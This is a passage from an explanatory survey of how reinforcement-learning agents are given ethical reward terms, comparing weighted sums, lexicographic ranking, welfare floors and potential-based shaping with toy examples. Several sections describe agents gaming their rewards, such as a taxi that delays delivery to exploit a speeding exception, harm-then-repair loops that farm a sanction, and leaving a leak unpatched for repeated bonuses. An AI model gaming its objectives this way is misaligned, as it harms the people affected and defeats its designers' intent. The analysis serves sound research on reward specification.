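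Some simple numbers show why. Suppose a delivery and a rescue each earn 1 before weighting, the discount factor is 0.9, and an episode ends with the delivery. From the start, the agent could deliver in 10 steps, or rescue the person in 6 and deliver in 14. The rescue is worth it if

w × 0.9⁶ + 0.9¹⁴ > 0.9¹⁰,

so a weight of 0.23 is enough. Now put the agent one step from its destination, with the person ten steps away in the other direction. It can deliver in 1 step, or rescue in 10 and deliver in 21. The weight now has to exceed 2.3, because a reward that is one step away loses far more through delay than one that was distant anyway.

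The calculated weight would be even larger if the episode continued after the delivery. The agent could then deliver first and rescue the person two steps later than otherwise. This does little harm if the person is in no danger, but it slightly lowers the ethical return, and the reference policy must have the highest ethical return possible. Preventing the delay would take a weight of about 12, so ethical embedding can require a very large weight to rule out a trivial fault.

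Dargasz trained an agent with a weight of 3.45, a little below the calculated value. Over 1,000 test episodes it made every delivery, pushed nobody off the bridge, and rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which a person fell in. It also learned to wait at the spot where the person was going to fall. These results are as good as they could be, but they are averages over whole episodes and don't show what the agent does in the rare states that require the largest weight.

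According to Dargasz, the method is limited to environments without chance, because it assumes each action leads to exactly one next state. This limit seems to apply to the single-agent program and not to the idea itself, because apples in the Ethical Gathering Game grow back at random.

### Fitting the weight to human guilt

A designer could also measure how much people care about harming others and give agents the same concern. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried this with data from an earlier experiment on 40 people. Participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. In some rounds, the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

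Mehta and Shah estimated how much a partner's bad outcome lowered the participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice and when the partner had. They took the difference between the two estimates, 1.118, as a measure of guilt and used it as the weight.

They then trained two agents on a similar lottery. The agents take turns choosing for both over 20 rounds. If the agent that chooses takes the risk and its partner gets less than the lottery's average payoff, the weight times the shortfall comes off its own reward. Mehta and Shah compared four weights:

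| Weight | How they chose it | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guilt | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | Fixed constant | 0.150 |
| 1 | Full shortfall | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | Fitted to human data | 0.459 |
| | People choosing for a partner | 0.484 |

The fitted weight came closest to human behaviour. Mehta and Shah conclude that designers should "sweep less and measure more", but their results don't support this advice. The share of safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, and the fitted weight was the largest of the four. If the trend from 1 to 1.118 continued, a weight of about 1.17 would match people even better. Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once, so luck could explain part of the difference between the two largest weights.

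The estimate of 1.118 is very uncertain. Its standard error is 7.39, which gives a 95% interval from about −13 to 16, and the p-value is 0.44. The data are compatible with no guilt or with more than ten times the estimated amount. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result isn't statistically significant and treat the estimate as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

The units are an even bigger problem. In the human data, 1.118 is a number of happiness points on a scale from 0 to 100, but in the lottery it multiplies a shortfall in payoffs. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly. To make the weight meaningful, researchers would have to work out how much of their own payoff people would give up to avoid the guilt.

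A better estimate would still only describe how people behave, so Woodgate and colleagues' is-ought objection to copying norms also applies here. The guilt term doesn't specifically protect the worst-off, because it penalises a shortfall for the partner even when the partner is richer.

### How far a weight carries over

A change in the base rewards can make a weight useless. If RAWL-E's agents got 1.0 for eating, as the comparison group does, the one-step thresholds for ξ would be 0.5, or 0.25 with the penalty for a missed chance. RAWL-E's 0.4 would no longer be enough under the first rule. The scale of the ethical reward matters just as much. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that rescaling it doesn't change which behaviour their method produces, but this is because the method calculates a new weight each time. Someone who copies the old weight gets no such protection. (Critics of adding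 the rewards go further and argue that no finite weight is safe, since a large enough base reward can always outweigh it.)

Group size matters especially for a sanction based on the minimum. If k agents are tied at the bottom, it takes k throws to raise the minimum, and Tall gives up 0.3 on each throw but receives only one bonus. Without discounting, ξ then has to exceed 0.3k, which is 0.6 for two agents and 3 for ten. If Tall also receives the bonus for each throw that reduces the number of agents at the minimum, the threshold stays at 0.3 however many are tied.

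No experiment has tested how the calculated weight changes when only the number of agents changes. In the Ethical Gathering Game, the weight was 2.6 with both two agents and five, but the map, the survival threshold and the learning algorithm also differed, so the match may be a coincidence. The make-up of the group clearly matters, since in the other five-agent experiment the weight fell from 2.5 to about 1.72 when most of the agents were strong gatherers.

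Small changes to the environment can also change the necessary weight in ways that are hard to predict. Enlarging the donation box from one apple to five raised the weight from 2.2 to 2.6, but enlarging it to fifteen lowered it to 1.9. Dargasz had to repeat the calculation for every new layout of the bridge world, and one of the other layouts needed a weight of 2.39 instead of 3.56. Mehta and Shah limit their claim to environments that closely resemble the human experiment. A designer can reuse the method in a new environment, but should expect to have to find the weight again. For the five-agent search, that took one training run for the reference policy and six more to find the weight.

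## The case for ranking the ethical aim above the base reward

Under any ethical weight, there is some gain in base reward that would outweigh harm to the worst-off agent. Suppose Tall loses 100 for every day of life that its actions take from Short, and Short has 20 days left. Starving Short lowers Tall's reward by 2,000, so Tall will do it for a gain of 2,001. Multiplying the weight by ten raises the threshold to 20,000 but doesn't remove it. If the base reward has no upper limit, some possible gain will exceed the threshold however large the weight is.

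*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) argues against treating norm violations as a penalty on the reward, mainly because a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty. It compares this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. It also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. That would turn a reward of −5 into 0, so the agent would gain by breaking the rule, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

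The argument depends on there being no limit to what an agent can gain by doing harm. An agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, can never gain more than 10 this way, so a penalty above 10 is enough, at least if it is applied immediately. But the designer has to know the limit, and it has to hold wherever the agent is deployed.

A sum also hides how the agent traded the return against the minimum. With a weight of 0.5 per day, a return of 6 and a minimum of 5 days add up to 8.5, and so do a return of 4 and a minimum of 9 days. A designer can record the two parts separately, but an agent that learns only from the total can't tell these outcomes apart. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) make a related point about moral reasons in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Philosophers usually think a promise and a harm are reasons of different kinds, but a single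 reward signal turns both into numbers that can always be added.

### Choosing by rank

The first alternative is lexicographic selection, which works like the order of words in a dictionary: the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Alcaraz's agent learns two estimates for every action in every state. One is the expected number of violations from then on, and the other is the expected base return. It then chooses as follows:

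1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations.
2. From these, it picks the action with the highest expected return.

In one of Alcaraz's examples, a self-driving taxi approaches a customer on a city street. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking spot nearby.

| Action | Expected return | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
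| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The first step leaves 30 and 50 km/h, and the second leaves only 50. The taxi would drive on under the ranking even if the reward for stopping were a million, whereas under a weighted sum it would stop on the road unless the penalty for a violation were more than 40.

If discounting makes a violation tomorrow count for slightly less than one today, an agent that ranks violations first will give up any amount of reward to postpone an unavoidable violation by a single step. Alcaraz therefore recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations when episodes have a definite end.

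To protect the worst-off agent, a designer could have an agent first keep only the actions with the highest expected minimum, then choose among them by its own reward.

### Setting a floor

The second alternative, constrained learning, maximises the base reward subject to a limit. With a floor under the minimum, the problem is

maximise J(π) subject to M(π) ≥ b

where J(π) is the expected base return of policy π, M(π) is the expected minimum at the end of the episode, and b is the floor. A common way to solve it uses a multiplier λ:

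1. The agent trains to maximise J + λ(M − b).
2. The program compares M with the floor and updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − M)), where η is a small step size.
3. It repeats both steps. While the minimum is below the floor, λ rises and the minimum counts for more. When the minimum is above the floor, λ falls, though never below zero.

The multiplier is thus an ethical weight that the program adjusts during training. The designer chooses the floor rather than the weight, and "nobody should fall below five days" is easier to discuss than "the weight should be 0.5".

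When several agents learn, the designer also has to decide which agents the multiplier affects. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent raises its own multiplier while its constraint reward is below the threshold, and all agents act on the average of the multipliers. If only one agent in four is below the threshold, the average rises a quarter as fast as that agent's own multiplier.

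The usual method divides the penalty for breaking a shared constraint equally among the agents. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) lets their shares vary during learning, and shows that a different division can change the group's welfare even when the constraint stays exactly at its limit. This matters in the berry world, where penalising Short for its own hunger achieves little if only Tall can reach the berries.

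### One decision under three rules

Suppose Tall can pick berries for itself, for both agents, or only for Short.

| Action | Expected base return | Expected minimum in days | Sum at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick for itself | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Pick for both | 6 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Pick for Short | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

Tall picks for itself when it uses the sum, but the ranking makes it pick for Short, because 9 is the highest minimum. With a floor of 5 days, two actions are acceptable, and picking for both agents has the higher return.

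No weight would make the weighted sum agree with the floor, because picking for both is a compromise that a weighted sum can't produce. At a weight of 6/7 (about 0.86), Tall switches directly from picking only for itself to picking only for Short.

This is also a problem for the multiplier, since the agent is maximising a sum at each moment. If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, Tall first picks for itself and misses the floor by 3 days, so λ rises by 0.3. After three such rounds λ reaches 0.9, and Tall switches to picking for Short. The minimum is now 4 days above the floor, so λ drops to 0.5 and Tall goes back to picking for itself. The process settles into a seven-round cycle in which Tall picks for itself four times and for Short three times. The average minimum is exactly 5 days and the average return is about 7.4, which is better than the 6 from picking for both. But in the four rounds when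 Tall picks for itself, the worst-off agent gets 2 days.

If the floor is supposed to hold every time, the agent can apply it directly when choosing. It keeps every action whose expected minimum is at least 5 days and picks the most rewarding of these, which is picking for both. This is thresholded lexicographic selection, which Alcaraz describes in an earlier agent by Emery Neufeld. It is a cross between a ranking and a floor. (As with any expected minimum, single episodes can still end below 5 days.)

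### A taxi that waits for the evening

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from agents that follow norms such as "do not speed". Alcaraz's system combines lexicographic selection with a judge that decides after each action whether the agent broke a norm. The judge uses models of several stakeholders, which contain arguments about exceptions. In the taxi example, the company's model includes the argument that taxis may stop on the road. The law enforcement model includes the counterargument that this exception doesn't apply when a parking spot is nearby. If the norm still applies after the judge considers these arguments, and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

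Alcaraz trained agents for two million steps on a small grid where a taxi collects a passenger and delivers them to a building. In the first version, the agent learned to avoid norm violations and earned 77, close to the maximum of 79 possible without any. In the second, it earned the full 140.5, again without violations.

However, the agent waited until evening to deliver its passenger, because taxis that are running late are allowed to exceed the speed limit in the evening. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent that puts the minimum first might similarly change who counts towards it, for instance by letting a poor agent die if the program drops dead agents from the vector.

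These experiments show that an agent can learn two separate estimates and use them in order, but not that this works better than a sum, because Alcaraz compared only two kinds of ranking, one strict and one with some tolerance.

### Getting a ranking out of a sum

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, turn a ranking of norms into weights. Their "restraining bolt", named after a Star Wars device that makes droids obey, is a set of formulas that describe what counts as breaking each norm, with a punishment for each. In an ordered restraining bolt, the designer only ranks the norms, and the program finds the smallest punishments that work. It uses Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' calculation, but takes as its reference policy the one with the fewest violations of the highest-ranked norm, then of the second, and so on.

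Any policy that is optimal at the calculated weights is guaranteed to respect the ranking. Because violations are discounted over time, this guarantee has the problem with postponed violations described above. It also covers only optimal policies, so an agent that has learned imperfectly may still break the ranking.

In the main example, a merchant has to reach a market before sunset and should avoid dangerous areas. Reaching the market is the higher-ranked norm. The only route to the market crosses one dangerous area. An agent given only the norm against entering dangerous areas circles near its home until the episode ends. An agent given both norms in ranked order crosses the first dangerous area and avoids the second, although it would find more resources there.

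The calculated weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger, even though reaching the market is the more important norm. Besides the norm's rank, a weight depends on when and how often violations happen and how much base reward they bring, so a designer who guessed the weights from the ranking could easily get them wrong.

Neufeld and colleagues say this calculation is computationally intensive. It took about two and a half hours for the merchant's two norms. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, and each added norm multiplies the number of states. The method also stores its estimates in a table, which makes it impractical for most complex environments.

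The objection to "any sum" is too broad, because a sum can produce the same behaviour as a ranking in a finite environment that the designer knows completely. The objection still applies to a fixed weight when rewards may turn out larger than expected.

### What the trolley tests show

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 small environments based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley or push someone into its path. Each agent has its own goal, and the researchers score its conduct separately from that goal, against a ranked list of norms.

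The score is a weighted sum whose weights rise very steeply from the lowest norm to the highest. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. To get each higher weight, the program adds up all the lower weights, adds 1, and divides by a small number such as 0.01. With 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200. As a result, an improvement of one percentage point on a norm counts for more than perfect behaviour on everything below it.

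They compared four trained agents with one that acts at random. The first learned only from its task reward. The second also had the moral cost subtracted from its reward, which the paper calls expert reward shaping. The third used a multiplier to keep the cost below a threshold, and the fourth, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), used a different method for the same purpose. Here are three of the 14 results, where 1 is perfect:

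| Scenario | Task reward only | Shaped reward | Multiplier | CPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, with self-sacrifice | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.955 |
| Standard switch | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.297 |
| Seven-way switch | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.051 |

Rosen and colleagues highlight the contrast between 0.996 and 0.192 in the first row, which is less impressive given that the random agent scored 0.955. An agent can apparently score well in that scenario without learning anything, and training on the task reward alone made its conduct much worse. The other two rows are better evidence for shaping.

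The shaped agent had the highest score in all 14 comparisons. On individual high-priority norms, it often did about as well as CPO. The multiplier did surprisingly badly. It beat the agent with no moral cost in only four comparisons and lost in six.

This result does not show that ranking works better than adding, because the winning agent maximised a sum whose weights came from the ranking. The comparison also favoured that agent, because its training cost used much the same weights as the final score. A constrained agent has no reason to reduce the cost further once it is below the threshold, even though doing so would improve its score. None of the four agents chose its actions lexicographically, and Rosen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely benchmarked this approach.

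All three sets of experiments concern norms rather than the minimum. An agent can often reach zero violations and then pursue its own task. But if some action would always raise the minimum a little further, an agent that puts the minimum first never gets to its own task. A floor sets a level at which the agent can turn to its own task, so it seems a more natural way to give the worst-off priority.

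### Looking for a test of a welfare floor

Direct tests of a floor under the worst-off learning agent are hard to find. *SCALES* (Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh, 2022) comes close because it expresses many principles of fairness as constraints on a decision-maker. But it puts maximin in the objective, which takes the lowest reward at every step, and uses constraints for other principles, such as limits on the gap between people.

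Their results show why the choice of constraint matters. In a simulated health system, a program that maximised total reward gave subsidies only to men. Under at least three of the five fairness rules they tried, the program removed the disparity by refusing subsidies to everyone. A rule that only limits differences between groups allows this, but a floor, or minimum benefit, can prevent it. The people who benefit most receive a benefit of 8 with the subsidy and 6 without it, so a floor of 7 for that group would have stopped the program from refusing them.

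In a second test with two people over ten steps, Balakrishnan and colleagues limited the gap in benefits to 4. The gap exceeded 4 at some steps when the limit applied to the ten-step average, but stayed below 4 throughout when the limit applied at each step. A designer of a welfare floor must also choose whether to apply it to the average or at each step.

Later work on learning agents has also tended to constrain inequality. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) uses a multiplier to enforce a fairness constraint among agents that share a team reward. According to *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), such constraints often limit an index such as the Gini, and are easy to interpret but hard to transfer between environments.

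*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) tests a welfare floor for each individual, though it studies how an AI system should combine many people's preferences rather than how agents compete for resources. When the floor was raised, no group was left with very low welfare, but average welfare fell somewhat. This is encouraging, but the mechanism in this setting computes the best outcome directly, while learning agents first have to discover a policy that meets the floor.

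### What a strict ranking gives up

If Tall had a fourth action with a base return of 0 and an expected minimum of 9.1 days, then under a strict ranking it would give up its entire return of 4 to gain a tenth of a day for the worst-off agent. Tall would not do this with any weight below 40.

The gain might not even be real, because learned estimates contain errors. Two actions that are equally good for the worst-off agent may have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, and a strict ranking then discards the second, however much base reward it earns. Since two estimates from a neural network are almost never exactly equal, the base reward would hardly ever affect which action is chosen.

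Alcaraz's remedy is a tolerance margin. In his example, three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations, and returns of 10, 15 and 20. Under a strict ranking, the agent picks the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, the first two are both acceptable, and the agent picks the second because its return is higher. In one of the taxi environments, an agent with a tolerance of one violation took a short cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict agent.

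This brings back some of the trading that the ranking was meant to prevent. Small concessions also add up, as they do with the tolerance for near-ties. An extra 0.2 expected violations at each of ten decisions results in two more expected violations than necessary.

### When nobody can reach the floor

The tree in the simplified berry world can feed Tall and Short but nobody else. If a third agent joins, the three use fifteen days of life for every ten that the tree provides, so the group will eventually fall below any floor above zero.

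A multiplier works badly when the requirement it enforces can't be met. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent with the impossible task of never touching the ground. Its multiplier kept growing until the estimates it learned from diverged and its performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers, so that they can't grow without limit relative to the main reward, kept training stable when the agent needed a long time to find an acceptable policy. But no adjustment to the multiplier can make the requirement achievable if there aren't enough berries to meet it.

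The usual mathematical analysis assumes that this problem does not arise. For example, *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A designer can check this assumption for a small grid, but often cannot for a large environment.

At least for individual choices, thresholded selection can handle a floor that no action reaches by having the agent take the action that comes closest. The agent then behaves like one with a strict ranking until some action can reach the floor again.

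### The same order in every situation

Knoks and Slavkovik object to fixed rankings in general. In their example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is clearly more important than keeping the promise, but most philosophers think that in other situations a promise could matter more than someone's welfare. If a designer always ranks welfare above promises, even a trivial benefit justifies breaking a solemn promise.

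Knoks and Slavkovik direct this criticism at a later version of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which ranks several ethical values and includes the agent's own achievement among them. The criticism doesn't apply equally to every ranking. They regard achievement as self-interest, not morality, and object that the method sometimes ranks it above a moral value. If achievement always came last, they say, the agent would choose the most rational of the moral policies. A designer who ranks a single ethical aim above the base reward does something close to this.

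Their objection still has some force when the only ethical aim is to raise the minimum. An increase from 1 day to 2 may save a life, while one from 90 to 91 hardly matters, yet a strict ranking puts both above everything Tall could earn. With a floor at 5 days, the worst-off agent comes first only while the minimum is below 5, and Tall can otherwise get on with its own task.

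## Does comparing the state before and after an action reward the right behaviour?

The agent pursues whatever the ethical term rewards, whether a designer adds that term to the base reward or ranks it first. RAWL-E's sanction rewards any rise in the minimum and penalises any fall by the same amount, so an agent can gain reward without leaving anyone better off.

### Harm first, then repair

Suppose Tall can wreck part of Short's food store in one action and needs two actions to restore it. The minimum falls from 5 days to 3, then rises to 4 and back to 5. Tall loses ξ for the damage and gains ξ for each repair, so it finishes ξ ahead while Short is back where it started. Tall can then repeat the cycle.

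Discounting eats into the profit because the penalty comes first. One round is worth

−ξ + γξ + γ²ξ

which is positive when γ + γ² > 1, or when γ is above about 0.618. Designers usually choose a higher discount factor than that. At 0.9, a round brings 0.71ξ. If the repair takes three actions, the threshold drops to 0.54, and it approaches 0.5 as the repair gets slower. An agent that can choose should therefore do its damage quickly and its repairs slowly.

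An early failure of this kind appears in a 1998 account of a simulated bicycle, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle's trainers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. RAWL-E does penalise steps down, so a loop with as many steps down as up earns no net reward, but a loop with more steps up than down still can.

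Two variants of the sanction make the loop easier to profit from. Under the other penalty that Woodgate and colleagues describe, an agent is penalised only if it could have raised the minimum and didn't. If Tall could not have raised the minimum above 5 days, the damage goes unpenalised and the repairs still earn two bonuses. The second variant also counts the agents at the minimum, so more of the repairs can earn a bonus. Suppose one action takes two agents from 5 days to 3, and Tall then restores them one at a time. With the minimum alone, the three steps give −ξ, 0 and +ξ. With the count, the first repair earns ξ as well.

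The foragers in the berry experiments can't run this loop, since they have no way to damage each other's food. (Their base reward has a small loop of its own. Every throw pays 0.5, so two healthy agents could throw the same berry back and forth and collect each time.)

A designer could make the penalty larger than the bonus. At a discount factor of 0.9, all the bonuses an agent could collect afterwards add up to at most 9ξ, so a penalty of 9ξ makes every loop that starts with harm unprofitable. But the agent would then refuse to help whenever there was more than a one-in-ten chance of lowering the minimum instead.

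Another option is to reward agents only when the minimum reaches a new high. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions that language models write, notes that a one-time bonus can't be collected repeatedly, though it can still change what the agent prefers to do. Here, agents would also get no reward for repairing damage that someone else did, or for feeding an agent that was better off last week.

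### A term that can't be exploited and can't change anything

The more obvious fix is to score the size of the change. The path 5, 3, 4, 5 then gives rewards of −2, +1 and +1, which sum to zero, or to −0.29 with a discount factor of 0.9.

There is a well-known theorem about terms of nearly this form. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a score, and let the added term be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

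where s is the old state and s′ the new one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, this is the only kind of added term that is safe in this sense.

The proof of the first part is short. Over a history s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted terms are

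(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the matching term in the third, and so on. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies keep the same order.

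Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this to several agents. If all the other agents' policies are fixed, the term subtracts the same constant from the return of each policy the remaining agent could choose, so its best reply doesn't change. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive the extra term.

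For a designer who wants to protect the worst-off, this is bad news. If the potential is the minimum, a selfish policy that was optimal before is optimal afterwards. Take the simplified berry world, where a berry ripens every five days and both agents start with 20 days. If Tall eats every berry, the minimum just after each one is 15, 10, 5 and then 0 for good. If the two take turns, it alternates between 15 and 20. With a discount factor of 0.9 from one berry to the next, Tall's returns are:

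| | Eat every berry | Take turns | Weight at which taking turns wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 10 | 5.26 | |
| Term for direction only | −3.44 | −0.53 | 1.63 |
| Term for size, m′ − m | −17.20 | −2.63 | 0.33 |
| Potential-based term, γm′ − m | −20 | −20 | none |

Both policies lose 20, the starting minimum, under the potential-based term, so Tall's advantage from eating everything stays at 4.74 even if the weight is a million.

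An exact potential-based term is safe from loops because it can't change which behaviour is best for the agent, but the designer wanted to change exactly that. Any term that can make Tall share lies outside the theorem, so the designer has to check separately what else it makes Tall do.

### Choosing between equilibria

A potential-based term can still affect what agents learn, because it changes what they try during training. This may only help a single agent learn faster, but it may lead several agents to settle on a different equilibrium.

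Devlin and Kudenko tested potential-based shaping in a small game for two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a second stage, where the reward is 10 if both agents pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, agents without shaping learned to coordinate 72% of the time. This rose to 100% when the potential was high for coordination and fell to 0% when it was high for the mismatch. In the latter case, the agents took the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when doing so earned an extra reward of 30 that was not potential-based.

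The minimum could therefore still have a modest use as a potential. If a group has one equilibrium in which the worst-off agent does well and another in which it does badly, the extra term might guide the agents towards the first. This is an extrapolation, because Devlin and Kudenko's potentials favoured high joint reward. The extra term can't create a good equilibrium where there is none. In the game of Chicken, both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium because a driver always has a reason to go straight if the other swerves, and no potential removes that reason.

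The guarantee applies most simply to a potential that stays fixed during training. If a program estimates well-being with a model that is still learning, the potential changes. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on later proofs that cover such cases. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relationship between such a signal's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

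### What the plain difference really pays for

The row for size in the table differs from the potential-based row only by a missing γ, yet it changes Tall's behaviour at a weight of 0.33. The reason becomes clear when one splits the plain difference in two:

m′ − m = (γm′ − m) + (1 − γ)m′

The first part is potential-based, so over a whole history it adds up to −m₀, the starting minimum with its sign reversed. That leaves the second part to do all the work. Scoring the change in the minimum is therefore the same, up to a constant, as paying the agent (1 − γ) times the new minimum at every step:

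Σ γᵗ(mₜ₊₁ − mₜ) = (1 − γ)(m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …) − m₀

The factors 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of all future minima, minus the starting minimum. In the berry example, that average is 2.8 days if Tall eats everything and 17.4 if the agents take turns. Subtracting the starting minimum of 20 gives the figures in the table.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that shaping rewards without the discount factor γ are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Omitting γ is a bug if the shaping is only meant to speed up learning. But an ethical term is meant to change the best policy, and a before-and-after comparison can do that only because γ is missing.

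The derivation also shows that this term rewards keeping the minimum high, and doing so sooner rather than later, which is a defensible aim. An agent can't gain by causing harm and then repairing it, compared with leaving the minimum where it was, because the dip lowers the average. But because the term takes the minimum at each moment, turn-taking can look bad at every step even when it is good over time, as with the shared tool.

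### Where the episode stops

These sums are infinite, but training episodes end. If an episode stops after N steps, nothing cancels the last potential, and the agent keeps γᴺΦ(s_N). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can break the theorem. In its example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent's current state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

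Grześ's remedy is to count the potential of the last state as zero however the episode ends, including when it reaches a time limit. He warns that in games with several agents, a nonzero potential left in the last state can even create a new equilibrium. If play in Devlin and Kudenko's game stopped at the mismatch and that state had a potential of 30, the mismatch would be worth −10 + 30 = 20 and coordination only 10.

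With the plain difference, an extra γᴺm_N remains at the end. This equals the reward the agent would have received if the final minimum had lasted forever, which is reasonable if the others live on afterwards. It also removes the incentive to prolong the episode that the agent would have if the designer instead rewarded it for the level of the minimum at each step, with nothing at the end.

Without discounting (γ = 1), though, the sum is m_N − m₀, so only the final minimum matters once the starting state is fixed. Tall can let Short fall to one day for most of the episode and feed it just before the end without lowering the sum. If the program follows Grześ's rule and counts the final minimum as zero, the sum is −m₀ whatever the agents do, so the ethical term has no effect on which policy is best.

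### Compared with what?

Every agent in the berry world loses a day of life at each step, so the minimum across agents falls unless someone acts to prevent it. Comparing that minimum with its value in the previous state therefore penalises the agent for the passage of time.

In Woodgate and colleagues' procedure, each agent's health drops on its own turn, so the worst-off agent can itself receive the sanction. Short then receives this sanction for being hungry, even though it is meant to represent guilt.

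Suppose instead that everyone's health drops together, and that the rules let Tall take Short's berry. Short has 20 days left, counting the berry in its bag, the third agent has 45, and Tall has a berry to spare. The designer can compare the new minimum with the old one (20), with the minimum if Tall had waited (19), or with the highest minimum Tall could have achieved (29).

| Tall's action | New minimum | Against the previous state | Against doing nothing | Against the best action |
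|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a berry to Short | 29 | +9 | +10 | 0 |
| Eat | 19 | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Take Short's berry | 9 | −11 | −10 | −20 |

If the term scores the size of the change, all three baselines lead to the same choice here. Each column is the previous one plus a constant, because the baseline depends on the situation and not on what Tall chooses.

If the sanction depends only on direction, comparison with the previous state makes Tall lose ξ for eating and ξ for taking Short's berry, so Tall has no extra reason to leave the berry alone. Comparison with the best action has the same result. Only comparison with doing nothing distinguishes eating from theft, giving +ξ for the gift, 0 for eating and −ξ for the theft. In a world with steady decay, it is therefore by far the best match for a sanction of fixed size, as long as the designer accepts that letting Short starve carries no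 penalty.

Over several steps, the choice of baseline matters even when the reward depends on the size of the change, because an agent's actions can affect its next baseline. Suppose Short's water tank leaks and loses a day's worth of water at every step. Tall can patch the leak once or top up the tank each time, and either keeps the minimum at 20. If the reward compares each action with doing nothing, patching earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, because the tank no longer leaks. Topping up earns 1 at every step, which totals 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, so Tall earns more by leaving the leak unpatched.

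Comparison with the best action has the opposite fault. An agent without a berry can't miss a chance to throw one, so if Tall doesn't intend to share, it has a reason to avoid picking up berries, even ones it could have used later.

Tall no longer gains from the leak if the program compares the real world with one where Tall has done nothing from the start. Patching and topping up then both earn 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the program has to simulate this second history alongside the real one, and its errors will grow as the two diverge.

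The baselines also differ in the information they need. Comparing with the previous state takes two measurements of well-being. Comparing with doing nothing takes a prediction of what would have happened otherwise, and comparing with the best action takes such a prediction for every available move. A simulator that can rewind supplies these predictions directly. Outside a simulator, the agent needs a model of its environment, and where the model is wrong, the agent is rewarded or penalised for things it didn't do.

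Research on side effects, which tries to stop agents from causing damage that their task reward doesn't penalise, also has to choose a baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use one of the simplest, the agent's starting state. Their term takes the lower of each person's expected returns at the start and at the end, then averages these across people. Making someone worse off than at the start lowers the average, but making someone better off doesn't raise it.

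Because this rule counts only the final state, an agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for causing harm and then repairing it. The paper concedes that the best policy may still cause harm and then do just enough good to offset it. The starting state works as a baseline in the paper's workshop, where the agents work one after another. It would not work in the berry world, because everyone there would be worse off after ten steps than at the start, whatever Tall had done.

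Their use of expected returns does fix another problem. When Tall picks the last berry within Short's reach, Short's days of survival don't change but its expected return falls, so a term that compares expected returns would penalise Tall.

### When several agents act at once

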